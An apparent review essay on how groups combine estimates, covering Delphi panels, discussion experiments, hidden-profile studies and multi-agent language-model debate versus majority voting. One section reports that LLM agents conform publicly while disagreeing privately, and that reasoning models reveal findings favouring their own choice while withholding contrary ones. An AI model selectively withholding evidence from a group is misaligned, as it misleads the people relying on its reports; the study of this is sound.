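In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment that many people took as a warning against sharing estimates at all. They recruited 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, and paid them for accuracy. The students estimated six facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times each. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. When students saw others' answers, their estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly.

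Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had more hopeful results in a 2017 online experiment with 1,360 people. Participants made an estimate and revised it twice after seeing the average estimate of their contacts in a network of 40 people. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one person was connected to everybody else. In the equal networks, the estimates became more alike and their average became more accurate, because people with better first estimates revised them less. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's estimate, which made the average more or less accurate depending on where that estimate lay.

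The bridge guesses show how much a central position can matter. If everyone sees only the guess of 20 weeks and moves halfway towards it, the average rises from 13 to 16.5. If they see only the guess of 11, the average falls to 12, the correct answer.

The two experiments conflict less than their reputations suggest. Both found that estimates became more alike, and the diversity prediction theorem shows that this need not make the group less accurate. When all three bridge guesses move halfway towards the average, diversity falls from 26 to 6.5 and the average individual squared error falls from 27 to 7.5, but the crowd's squared error stays at 1. The average improves only if the people nearer the truth change their estimates less than the others do, and the network determines whether their influence can outweigh that of a badly informed person in a prominent position.

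Lorenz and colleagues showed participants the whole group's estimates, so nobody had a central position. On Becker's account, these groups should have improved slightly if the better-informed students were also the more stubborn ones. But the experiment had only 12 groups, so a slight improvement would have been hard to detect. Its lack of significant improvement is therefore compatible with a real improvement in the larger experiment.

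The spread of separate estimates gives a rough idea of how uncertain a group is, but sharing the estimates makes the spread a less reliable guide, even when the average stays the same or improves. Once people see each other's numbers, the spread shrinks without any new evidence, and Lorenz and colleagues found that the true value then often lay at the edge of the group's estimates or outside them. An organiser who wants to report uncertainty should therefore keep the first-round spread, whichever round supplies the final estimate.

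When a Delphi facilitator sends every panellist the same median, no panellist has a central position. But the facilitator still chooses which arguments to pass on and how to describe outliers, so the feedback can favour one side.

### Delphi with language models

A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, from preparation to analysis. Language models never drop out and can answer in minutes, so researchers have tried using them as panellists.

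Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, play both the experts and the organiser. Each expert had a randomly chosen nationality, education and field. In five fixed rounds, the experts answered open questions, the organiser turned their answers into statements, and the experts rated the statements from 1 to 5. The organiser then used the average ratings to write new open questions. The study has no accuracy figure because it aimed to explore possible futures. Bertolotti and Mari argue that such a panel puts negligible pressure on experts to follow the majority, because no expert has a stronger personality than another.

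In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had the same model play all 50 experts on a panel, with 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. They wanted the panel to estimate probabilities for claims about the safety of AI systems, and first tested it on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the model's training data ended. After each round, every expert received the panel's statistics and the individual answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

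The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the Metaculus community's and better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often events happened. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative, for example by always giving the overall rate at which events happen. The experiment doesn't show whether the later rounds helped, because Barrett and colleagues report no separate score for the first round.

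They did find that the experts tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Early disagreement is therefore a useful warning, and feedback rounds designed to produce consensus may remove it. The final forecast also gave more weight to experts whose estimates stayed stable across rounds. That makes sense if stubborn experts are better informed, as in the theory of hold-outs, but with 50 copies of one model it is unclear why one copy should know more than another.

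*Scalable Delphi*, which first appeared in February 2026, is the most thorough test so far. One model plays five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate and a written reason, then revises the estimate once after reading the mediator's summary. The result is the mean of the second-round estimates. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

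Many of the risks such a panel would assess have no known true value, so the researchers also tested it on quantities they could check. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one rate at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others and from descriptions of the agents. The estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.87 to 0.95. On one set, using the average for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. Memory doesn't seem to explain the results. When the models had to recall the rates for another set without any context, their errors averaged 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when they estimated them from the evidence.

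These are good results, but they come from a single round, as the list of model calls in the paper's revised version confirms. For one set of tasks, each model estimated 30 rates with four different amounts of background information. Five personas answering once each would need 30 × 4 × 5 = 600 calls, which is the number listed. No mediator took part, and no persona revised an estimate. The calibration test therefore supports averaging separate answers from five personas, but it can't show that Delphi's feedback adds anything.

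The researchers did use both rounds when they compared the panel with human experts. Two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker would be to create working malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of one human panel, and the Opus panel within 12.8. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, this measures similarity to people, not accuracy. No one has tested how much the second round adds to the accuracy of the first, though a test would be cheap, since the whole two-round comparison with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

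Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the estimates in that comparison by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. *Scalable Delphi* interprets this as a sign that the Delphi structure matters more than the personas' knowledge. The underlying model may matter more than either, which would also explain why a single round did so well.

### How a mediator's summary removed the right answer

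A case in the paper's appendix shows how a second round can do harm. The panels had to estimate the average ransom after a cyberattack with AI help. The background material gave $550,000 as the average payment among victims who pay, and 30% as the share of victims who pay. The wording left it unclear whether to count victims who pay nothing, which would lower the average to $165,000. The question's designers meant to count only victims who pay, and the human experts read it that way.

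In the first round, four of the five Opus personas started from the lower figure and gave estimates between $170,000 and $180,000 for the weakest AI system. The fifth started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. The mediator reported the minimum, the mean of $254,000 and the maximum, and added that one expert was notably higher. The fifth persona then cut its estimate to $275,000, saying it had been an outlier and should moderate its answer.

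GPT-5.1's panel had split in the same way, but the lone dissenter kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were probably confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

The mediator could not have passed on the real cause of the disagreement in the Opus panel. Several personas went from $550,000 to $165,000 in their private reasoning, but their written explanations mentioned only minor points, such as slightly better identification of valuable data. Asking for reasons is not enough if the reasons leave out the step people disagree on. When the researchers reworded the question, every first-round estimate for the weakest system was within 6% of $550,000. An IDEA discussion might also have exposed the problem, because it is partly meant to find differences in how people read a question.

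This case also contradicts Bertolotti and Mari's view that the majority exerts no pull on model panellists. Models often seem to pay this much attention to the panel. In a larger set of estimates, the GPT-5.1 and Opus personas referred to the panel's average or feedback in 46% and 50% of their explanations, compared with 0.6% for human experts. These figures cover both rounds, and the first has no feedback to cite, so the models presumably mentioned it in nearly every second-round explanation. A model can still mention the average without following it, as GPT-5.1's dissenter did.

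Feedback within a panel also can't correct an error that all its members share. For the strongest AI system, the Opus personas estimated an average of 176 active attackers in the first round, and the GPT-5.1 personas estimated 27. After the second round, the panels' medians were 175 and 27. Both panels had listed much the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement, but they disagreed widely about how much AI would increase that number. Neither panel saw the other's estimates, so another round within each would probably not have narrowed the gap. In a panel that included both models, the members would at least have seen that they disagreed.

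## When discussion beats separate answers

Discussion can sometimes produce an answer that a vote over separate answers would miss. One member of the group may be able to prove the right answer to the others, or the members may know different facts that settle the question once combined.

### Answers that one member can prove

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known puzzle of the first kind, the **selection task**. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break it. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule allows a consonant on its back. Wason first gave the task to 128 students, and only five solved it, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*.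 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone.

People who discuss the task do much better. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites three comparisons in which groups had success rates of 70%, 50% and 63%, compared with 9%, 9% and 20% for people working alone. A majority vote would not have achieved this, because if five people are each right 9% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right less than 1% of the time.

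The psychologist Patrick Laughlin is closely associated with an explanation called **truth wins**, in which one member who finds the answer can convince the rest. A group of n people then succeeds whenever at least one of them would have succeeded alone. If each person has probability p of succeeding alone, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 38% for p = 9% and n = 5. A group would need 13 members to reach 70% this way, and discussion groups are normally much smaller, so some groups probably worked out an answer that no member had at the start. Laughlin and colleagues reported in 2002 that groups did better than the best individuals on puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit.

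Having a correct member isn't enough for a group to reach the right answer. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* explains that a group settles on the correct answer when its members share concepts that let one of them demonstrate that an answer is right or wrong. The strength of the argument then predicts whether the majority gives way, while the speaker's confidence and simply stating the correct answer do not.

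People might improve on a second attempt even without talking to anyone. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* includes a solo control to check this. Participants judged how far carbon dioxide emissions must fall to stabilise the amount in the atmosphere, a cut that people usually underestimate. Ten minutes of discussion in groups of four significantly raised the success rate, while ten minutes of reflection alone or discussion in pairs did not. Participants began with many different wrong lines of reasoning, and the discussions helped them find the flaws. The larger groups did not do better merely because they had more members who already knew the answer.

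### Small debates inside a large crowd

Few practical questions have an answer that anyone can prove in ten minutes, but *Thinking together* lists studies in which discussion also improved medical diagnosis, lie detection, and economic and political forecasts. The best-known evidence for numerical estimates is *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018).

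The researchers ran their experiment at a public event in Buenos Aires with 5,180 people. Each participant privately answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone privately answered all eight again. The main comparison used the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete data.

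The average of just four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. A second chance to answer doesn't explain this, because on the four questions that nobody had discussed, averaging the revised estimates instead of the first ones reduced the error by less than 3%.

Under Page's formula, averaging reduces scatter but not shared bias, which helps explain how the average of four groups' answers can be more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers. Suppose people's estimates of how long a bridge repair will take are on average five weeks too low, with a standard deviation of ten weeks. The average of 1,400 independent estimates has an expected squared error of 5² + 10²/1,400, or about 25. If discussion halves the bias and groups' agreed answers have a standard deviation of seven weeks, the average of four groups' answers has an expected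 squared error of 2.5² + 7²/4, or about 18.5. A single group's answer would have an error of about 55, compared with 45 for the average of five independent estimates.

The data show a similar pattern. Groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates, although the evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.03). After the discussion, estimates were closer together within groups but further apart between groups. Agreed answers from one or two groups were no better than the average of five or ten first estimates, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Averaging the revised estimates of five people, each from a different group, also beat the whole crowd's first estimates.

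Navajas and colleagues tested whether the groups had simply found a better way to combine their members' first estimates. They applied seven rules to those estimates, including taking the median, following the most confident member and giving more weight to people who later changed their estimates least. The groups' answers were more accurate than the estimates produced by any of the seven rules. In a repeat with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their agreement.

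The main comparison somewhat favors discussion, because the large crowd's answer was a mean, which a few very high guesses can pull upwards. The researchers removed extreme outliers and tried medians within groups, but neither is the same as taking the median of the whole crowd. The result is also based on only four discussed questions.

The Buenos Aires experiment doesn't conflict with that of Lorenz and colleagues, whose students saw each other's estimates but couldn't discuss them. It also isn't an argument against independent rounds, because every participant committed to an estimate before the discussion and the groups worked separately, so an error in one group could not spread to the others. No groups skipped the private estimates, so we can't tell whether that first round helped.

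### Hidden profiles

In the selection task, everyone sees the same cards. A **hidden profile** is a decision in which the members hold different facts, and each member's share of the facts points to the wrong option. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, introduced the design. In their simplest example, three people choose between two candidates. Seven equally convincing facts favour Candidate A and four favour Candidate B, but each person knows only some of them:

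| Member | Facts for Candidate A | Facts for Candidate B | Choice when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

In a sealed vote, B wins unanimously. Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't help, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows with a similar case about a criminal suspect. The group can find the better candidate only if its members exchange facts.

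Stasser and Titus tested whether groups do this. Students read about three invented candidates for student president and met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes, while each rival had four positive, eight neutral and four negative ones. In some groups, every student read all the attributes. In the others, each student saw all of A's negative attributes but only two of the positive ones, a different pair for each student. The researchers told all the students that other members might have information they lacked.

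When everyone had all the information, 83% of groups chose A, compared with 18% when the information was split. Discussion often reinforced the initial error. In the groups whose information consistently favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. The seven groups with split information that chose A all happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

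Stasser and Titus attribute this to two biases in what people mention. A fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up, and people tend to bring up facts that support their current preference. The first bias alone can mislead a group. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, although its members know four for B and seven for A.

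Later studies found the same difficulty. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among members than when everyone had all of it. According to *Consilience* (2026), these groups also spent much more of their discussion on shared information than on unshared information. In an experiment on choosing the winner of a teaching award, Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected decision quality.

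These results compare discussion with groups that had every fact from the start, so they don't show whether discussion is worse than separate answers. For a designer who can't give everyone all the facts, a sealed vote would be the fairer comparison. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports both comparisons for people on three hidden profile tasks. Accuracy was 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, about three times as high but still well below the 60.4% among people who had all the facts.

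### How an early verdict gets in the way

Participants in an independent-first protocol usually give a verdict before discussion, and in a hidden profile that verdict is almost certain to be wrong. This would be harmless if they dropped it when they heard the missing facts. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, tested whether they do.

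Students had to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. The researchers divided the information about the candidates into three lists, each of which favoured the wrong candidate, although the full information favoured the right one. Some students read one list, stated a preference and then read the other two. Others received all three lists together. A third set of students read a single list containing every fact once. Other students worked in real groups of three, in which each member read one list and stated a preference before the discussion.

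| Procedure | Correct final choices |
|---|---|
| One list, preference, two more lists | 4 of 16 people (25%) |
| Three lists together | 14 of 18 people (78%) |
| One complete list | 13 of 15 people (87%) |
| One list each, preference, group discussion | 1 of 15 groups (7%) |
| One complete list each, preference, group discussion | 5 of 5 groups (100%) |

The students in the first two rows saw the same lists, and none of them talked to anyone. Those who had first formed a preference mostly kept it. One explanation, which Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had proposed in 2003, is that people look more critically at facts that contradict their preference, find more faults in them, and so give them less weight. This could happen even if people had no wish to defend their earlier choice.

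The effect would limit even a perfect discussion. If each member has a 25% chance of recognising the right candidate after hearing everything, a group of three has a 58% chance of including at least one member who does. Even if that member always convinced the others, about 42% of groups would still fail. Faulmüller and colleagues likewise estimate that almost half of groups would fail for this reason alone.

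The samples are small, and the students who stated a preference also read the lists in stages, while the others received them together. The experiment therefore can't show whether the harm came from recording a verdict or from forming an impression based on partial evidence. If it came from the impression, not asking for a verdict would help little, because people would form an impression anyway.

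Hearing other people's verdicts causes a separate problem. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, gave some participants invented information about their fellow group members' preferences. Those participants paid less attention to the facts, so they were less likely to solve a hidden profile than participants who heard nothing about preferences. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society's digest that 90% of group discussions start with members exchanging their preferences. An independent round delays this exchange, but reading out the sealed verdicts at the start of the discussion brings it back.

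### Collecting evidence instead of verdicts

The independent round could collect facts instead of verdicts. Each participant would privately submit what they know, and the organiser would give everyone the combined list before anyone records a verdict. In the bridge example, A would submit the contractor's notice rather than the word "late". B and C would read the notice before they had an answer to defend and without knowing what A had concluded from it.

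One drawback of sharing facts before verdicts is that nobody records what each participant would have concluded alone, which makes it harder to tell later whether the group improved on its members. Participants who reason from the same list may also make more similar errors, particularly if the list contains a mistake. If all participants have the same evidence from the start, as reviewers of one paper mostly do, there are no missing facts to collect and separate verdicts are the more useful record. A direct test would compare groups that begin by submitting facts with groups that begin by submitting verdicts. The experiment with the three lists comes close, but its relevant comparison was between individuals rather than groups.

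Probabilities look like a compromise, since they carry more information than a verdict. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, work out when they are enough. If the agents' private observations are independent once the true answer is given, their probabilities contain everything the group needs. With common prior odds O₀ and individual odds O₁, …, Oₙ, the correct combined odds are

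O₁ × … × Oₙ / O₀ⁿ⁻¹

The division stops the group from counting the shared starting point n times. Suppose three sensors on a machine are each 70% reliable, and a fault is initially as likely as not. If two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't, the combined odds of a fault are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70%. The agents would get the same result by exchanging the raw readings.

The rule fails when facts matter only in combination. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it knows. The formula gives odds of 1 × 1 / 1, which is still 50%. If the agents tell each other the types, they can see whether the connectors match. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave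 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing the specifications to a model gave 60 out of 60. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their loss of accuracy came entirely from sharing probabilities instead of specifications.

Submitting evidence in advance also has a limit, because people and agents may know far more than they can write down. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of up to 64 service decisions and another agent the code to look up. With messages limited to 64 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), sending as much of the table as possible produced 74 correct answers out of 100. When the second agent first asked for the entry it needed, all 100 were correct. The advantage of asking disappeared when both agents knew the code from the start, or when a compressed format let the whole table fit into one message.

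Interaction is therefore most useful when participants don't know which of their facts the others need, and it depends on someone asking. A small Google model left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first then produced 35 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 37 from sending the table.

### Hidden profiles for language models

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people during a disaster. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, and that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and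 the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Only North Hill is safe, and its driveway remains open.

Across 15 models, groups with split information averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the information averaged 80.7%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them. The low accuracy before discussion also comes partly from how the researchers built the test. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those on which it was right at most 20% of the time with partial information and at least 80% with full information. The difference between partial and full information is therefore weak evidence of how common such problems are, and the effect of discussion is more informative.

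The researchers tried several changes to the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an extra agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short exchange of facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its information in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

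The last procedure is close to an independent round that collects evidence. It nearly solves the problem, which shows that the agents could use the facts but had not been sharing them. Discussion followed the disclosure, so the test doesn't show how much the later arguments added. They probably added little, since single agents with all the facts already do well.

In each of the short exchange's two rounds, every agent shares only one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Telling agents to share everything worked less well. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 46.7% with that instruction, compared with 36.7% when the researchers told the agents that their information differed and about 20% with a general request to cooperate.

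Larger groups did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in groups of three and 2.3% in groups of seven, although the group sizes used different tasks and the largest groups had only five. When each member holds a separate fact, more agents in a larger group have to share theirs before the group can find the answer.

Pooling the facts doesn't guarantee that a group will weigh them properly. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites a study in which a language model facilitator got people to share more information without improving their final decisions. In the paper's own experiment, a model gave more weight to facts labelled as known to more members, a bias that also occurs in human groups. An organiser who pools evidence should probably list each fact once and leave out how many people submitted it, unless the number of independent sources is evidence that the fact is true.

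### Dissent that agents keep to themselves

Agents may also fail to reveal that they disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, measured this by asking for each agent's answer twice in every round, once in public and once in a separate query that promised privacy. They don't assume that the private answer is what the model really believes.

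In their main task, five agents chose between two job candidates. The shared briefing contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so the evidence they saw favoured the weaker one by four to three. Informed agents had enough extra evidence to choose correctly alone. The researchers included between zero and three informed agents to set the group's starting accuracy at 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Even with no informed agents, the group's combined findings favoured the stronger candidate by 11 to 8.

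After an independent round, the agents had three rounds of discussion. In each, every agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one private finding. To measure what discussion added to a vote, the researchers compared the majority after the last round with the majority in the independent round. They tested nine models. In some runs they told the models to state their honest answer even if everyone else disagreed, in others they said that the team valued agreement, and in others they gave no instruction.

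Mansuri and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of a group in which almost everyone starts out wrong. It uses three rates:

- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority publicly states the majority's answer.
- The internalisation rate, a, is how often such an agent also adopts that answer privately.
- The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often agents facing disagreement move to the right answer than away from it.

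The correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate of withholding dissent is about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 20% of the time, correction (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) outweighs internalisation (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10), and a correct minority can win over the group. If they withhold it 80% of the time, correction falls to 0.12, internalisation rises to 0.40, and the minority view dies out.

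As this predicts, discussion helped less in settings where withholding was further above the critical value. Agents withheld more when instructed to value agreement and less when instructed to be honest. The same relationship appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses. The relationship was unclear on a test in which each agent held one of the documents needed to answer a question. On that test, agents moved away from the right answer more often than towards it, and discussion helped little.

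To test cause and effect, the researchers replaced the public answers of four models. The gain almost disappeared when they made every agent state the visible majority's answer. Publishing the private answers instead raised the gain only for GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four. The other three, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private.

Hidden disagreement therefore seems to be the smaller problem for newer models. The measure of withholding also counts agents that changed their minds in the same round, perhaps for good reasons. In models that reason before answering, most of the cases counted as withholding were of this kind, and both the private answer and the visible evidence supported the majority. Recording answers before discussion would preserve these agents' dissent, while a secret ballot afterward would recover little of it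 because their private answers have already changed.

In this experiment, all six models gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off (or set to the minimum for one model that doesn't allow switching it off). Without reasoning, they were also less likely to privately adopt the majority's answer. Reasoning models tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice and withhold contrary ones. GPT-4o mini more often revealed enough evidence to settle the question, but was worse at using it. The larger gain from discussion doesn't mean that models give better answers overall without reasoning.

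The equation also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong first majority. It tracks only who gives which answer and has no term for new facts. The recoveries it missed happened when private findings became part of the shared evidence. An organiser can make sure these findings are shared by collecting them before the agents start to agree.

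## What debate rounds add to a first vote among language models

In most multi-agent debates, the agents answer alone before they read each other's answers, so the organiser could take a vote at that point and stop. Every later round uses more computing time, so the extra rounds are worth running only if the final vote is better than the first.

### An early gain, and a problem with scoring

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate worked better than majority voting. They compared four ways of using the model then behind ChatGPT: a single answer, one answer that the model then criticised and revised, a majority vote over separate answers, and a debate among three copies of the model.

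| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Single answer with self-criticism | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate scored almost 13 points higher than the majority vote on arithmetic. Its 4-point lead on the school problems is about the same size as the standard error of either score, so it could be chance. Debate also raised accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 63.9% to 71.1%, but that comparison did not include a majority vote. In a few published examples, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers can't do.

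Debate's lead over voting may have come partly from how a program extracted the final answers from the agents' text. Choi and colleagues repeated the school math test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and scored it two ways. With the earlier extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When every agent had to end with its answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The earlier method had missed many correct answers, which lowered the vote's score more than debate's. This makes the 2023 result much weaker evidence for debate, though it doesn't prove that result wrong, since the models differ.

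### How much the first vote explains

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of questions to groups of five agents, all running either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. They tried three kinds of debate. In the first, every agent read all the others' answers. In the second, each agent read only some of them, and in the third, a central agent combined the answers. Debates lasted two, three or five rounds.

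| Average over seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate versions | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates did worse. When all the Qwen agents read each other, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

The vote's lead over debate varied by task. For Qwen, the whole lead came from arithmetic, where the vote beat a two-round debate by 99% to 76%, and from the school math problems. On the other five sets, the same debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. Llama's vote was still ahead on those five sets, but only by about 1.4 points. Wrong answers to a calculation can be any number, so they seldom match, which probably helps the vote. On multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers match more often, voting and debating did about equally well.

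Choi and colleagues also tested three copies of GPT-4 on four of the sets. The vote and the debates never differed by more than about 1.5 points. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none reasons at length before answering.

### Why an even exchange leaves the average unchanged

To explain the result, Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, debate among similar agents is a martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

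Choi and colleagues model each agent as having a positive weight for every possible answer. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those weights, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws an answer according to those probabilities. Overall, it gives the correct answer with probability p = α₁/S, where α₁ is the weight on the correct answer and S is the sum of all the weights. They treat p as the agent's belief in the correct answer. An agent with the same p but a larger S has a firmer opinion.

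In each round, the agent reads n answers from the previous round, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer every time that answer appears. If c of the n answers are correct, then

New belief = (α₁ + c) / (S + n)

The expected number of correct answers is n × p̄, where p̄ is the average belief of the agents it reads. Since α₁ = S × p,

Expected new belief = (S × p + n × p̄) / (S + n)

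This is a weighted average of the agent's own belief and its neighbours' average belief. If the two beliefs are equal, the expected new belief is p.

Suppose an agent has weights of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so its belief is 0.6. It reads five answers from agents whose beliefs also average 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the agent's expected new belief is still (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6. In a single debate, the agent's belief can rise to 0.8 if all five answers are right or fall to 0.4 if only one is, but over many debates these changes average out to zero.

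The condition holds when agents start with identical beliefs and all read each other, or when every agent reads only itself. It can fail when agents sit in a ring and read only their neighbours, though Choi and colleagues found that such debates came close to meeting it in practice.

Using agents of different ability doesn't by itself raise the average belief in the right answer. Suppose three agents have a belief of 0.8 in the right answer and two have a belief of 0.3, and each has a total weight of 5. After one exchange, the expected belief is 0.7 for the first three and 0.45 for the other two, so the average stays at 0.6. It rises only if the better-informed agents also hold their beliefs more firmly. If the three accurate agents had a total weight of 15, their expected belief would fall only to 0.75, and the average would rise to 0.63. The "hold-outs" in Delphi panels were supposed to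 improve the panel's average in the same way.

### How a flat average can weaken the vote

Debate can make the final vote less accurate even if no agent becomes less accurate on average. Voting improves accuracy when agents make different mistakes, and debate makes their mistakes more alike.

In the example, five agents who are each right 60% of the time and answer independently have a correct majority 68% of the time. After one exchange, all five have counted the same answers, so they share a new belief. That belief still averages 0.6, but it is 0.8 in some debates and 0.4 in others, so the agents tend to be right or wrong together. Their majority is now correct about 67% of the time. If they kept talking until they always agreed, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as one agent.

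The data only partly fit this model. Choi and colleagues published the agents' average accuracy after each round and describe it as essentially flat. Between the first and fifth rounds, Qwen's average accuracy changed by no more than about a point on four of the seven sets, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

These figures also seem to start after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on school math, compared with 54.0% and 77.4% in the first round of the published series. If that round is the first exchange, as the paper's notation implies, reading other agents' answers lowered math scores substantially, which a neutral model doesn't predict. The agents may have talked each other out of correct answers, or they may have stopped writing their answers in the required format. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

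### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. In their model, an agent's response depends on how it understands the question, which they call a latent concept. The true concept makes a correct answer most likely. Agents read each other's responses and use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about which concept is right.

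The two models differ in how a correct response affects the agents who read it. In Choi and colleagues' model, every answer adds 1 to a count, whether it is right or wrong. Hu and colleagues treat responses as evidence about the truth and assume that at least one of the first responses fits the true concept better than any other concept. Such a response moves the agents who read it towards the truth, and they prove that the debate then ends with a more accurate answer than the first vote.

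Suppose one agent gives a good argument that is four times as likely under the true concept as under its rival, and two other agents give poor arguments for the wrong answer, each 1.5 times as likely under the rival. Together, the three responses favour the truth by 4/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 1.8 to 1, even though a majority vote would pick the wrong answer. But if the two poor arguments are each three times as likely under the rival, the responses favour the wrong answer by 9 to 4, and the agents move away from the truth. A good response therefore moves the agents toward the truth only if it outweighs the misleading ones combined. The published proof omits this condition and counts any round with one good response as progress.

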